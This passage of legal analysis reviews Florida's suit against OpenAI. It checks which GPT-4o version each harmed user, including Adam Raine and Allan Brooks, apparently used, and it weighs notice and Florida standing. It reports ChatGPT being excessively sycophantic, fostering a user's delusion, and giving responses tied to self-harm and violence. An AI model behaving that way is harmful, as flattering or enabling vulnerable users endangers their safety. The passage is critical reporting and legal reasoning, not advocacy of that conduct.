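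Florida says Raine died on the day Altman's TED interview was recorded, which it dates to 15 April. Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT came after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations in June, and by the autumn GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, although paying subscribers could still choose the older model. Florida gives only the year for Nelson and Enneking. All five may therefore have used a model called GPT-4o, but there is no evidence that they used the version OpenAI was apologising for.

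The lawsuits over the university shooting contain a similar mistake. Joshi and Askins both cite OpenAI's admission that testers thought the April update felt slightly off, but the company released that update a week after the attack.

Florida's argument would be stronger if it focused on the late-March version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored after the withdrawal and which was also too sycophantic by Altman's account. That version was probably the default in the last weeks of Raine's life, during Brooks's delusion and when Van Rootselaar described gun violence in June. OpenAI had adjusted its instructions in between, so the behaviour may not have been identical. Most of Raine's seven months also came before late March. OpenAI's records should show which version produced each conversation.

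### Who OpenAI knew about, and where they lived

| Case | Notice of this user before the harm | User in Florida? | User under 18? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam Raine | Software flags, according to his parents; no known human review | No | Yes |
| Florida State University | None reported | Yes | No |
| Allan Brooks | None reported; he contacted support afterwards | No | No |
| Tumbler Ridge | Staff reviewed her conversations and banned her | No | 18 at the time of the shooting |

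For Raine, Brooks and the university shooting, Florida mostly has to rely on general notice, meaning that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could respond badly to certain kinds of people. OpenAI had some general notice before all three. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 mentioned advice on crimes and self-harm, and the company warned about emotional dependence in 2024. This may be enough for the negligence count, but it is less persuasive for gross negligence, which requires conscious disregard.

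The two cases involving universities are the state's most natural Florida cases. Enneking also lived in Florida, according to his family's lawyers, but the state doesn't mention this. The omission is surprising because he is one of the five users the state connects to GPT-4o, and his death would be an injury to a Floridian uncomplicated by a third party's crime.

Raine is the only user in the 13 cases whom Florida identifies as a minor, and he lived in California. The state calls Nelson a teenager, but the article it cites describes him as a college student. So Florida accuses OpenAI of endangering the state's children but doesn't name a Florida child whom ChatGPT harmed. It can sue over data collection or advertising without such a case, but for the claims that require an injury in Florida, evidence from a local family would help much more than another out-of-state case.
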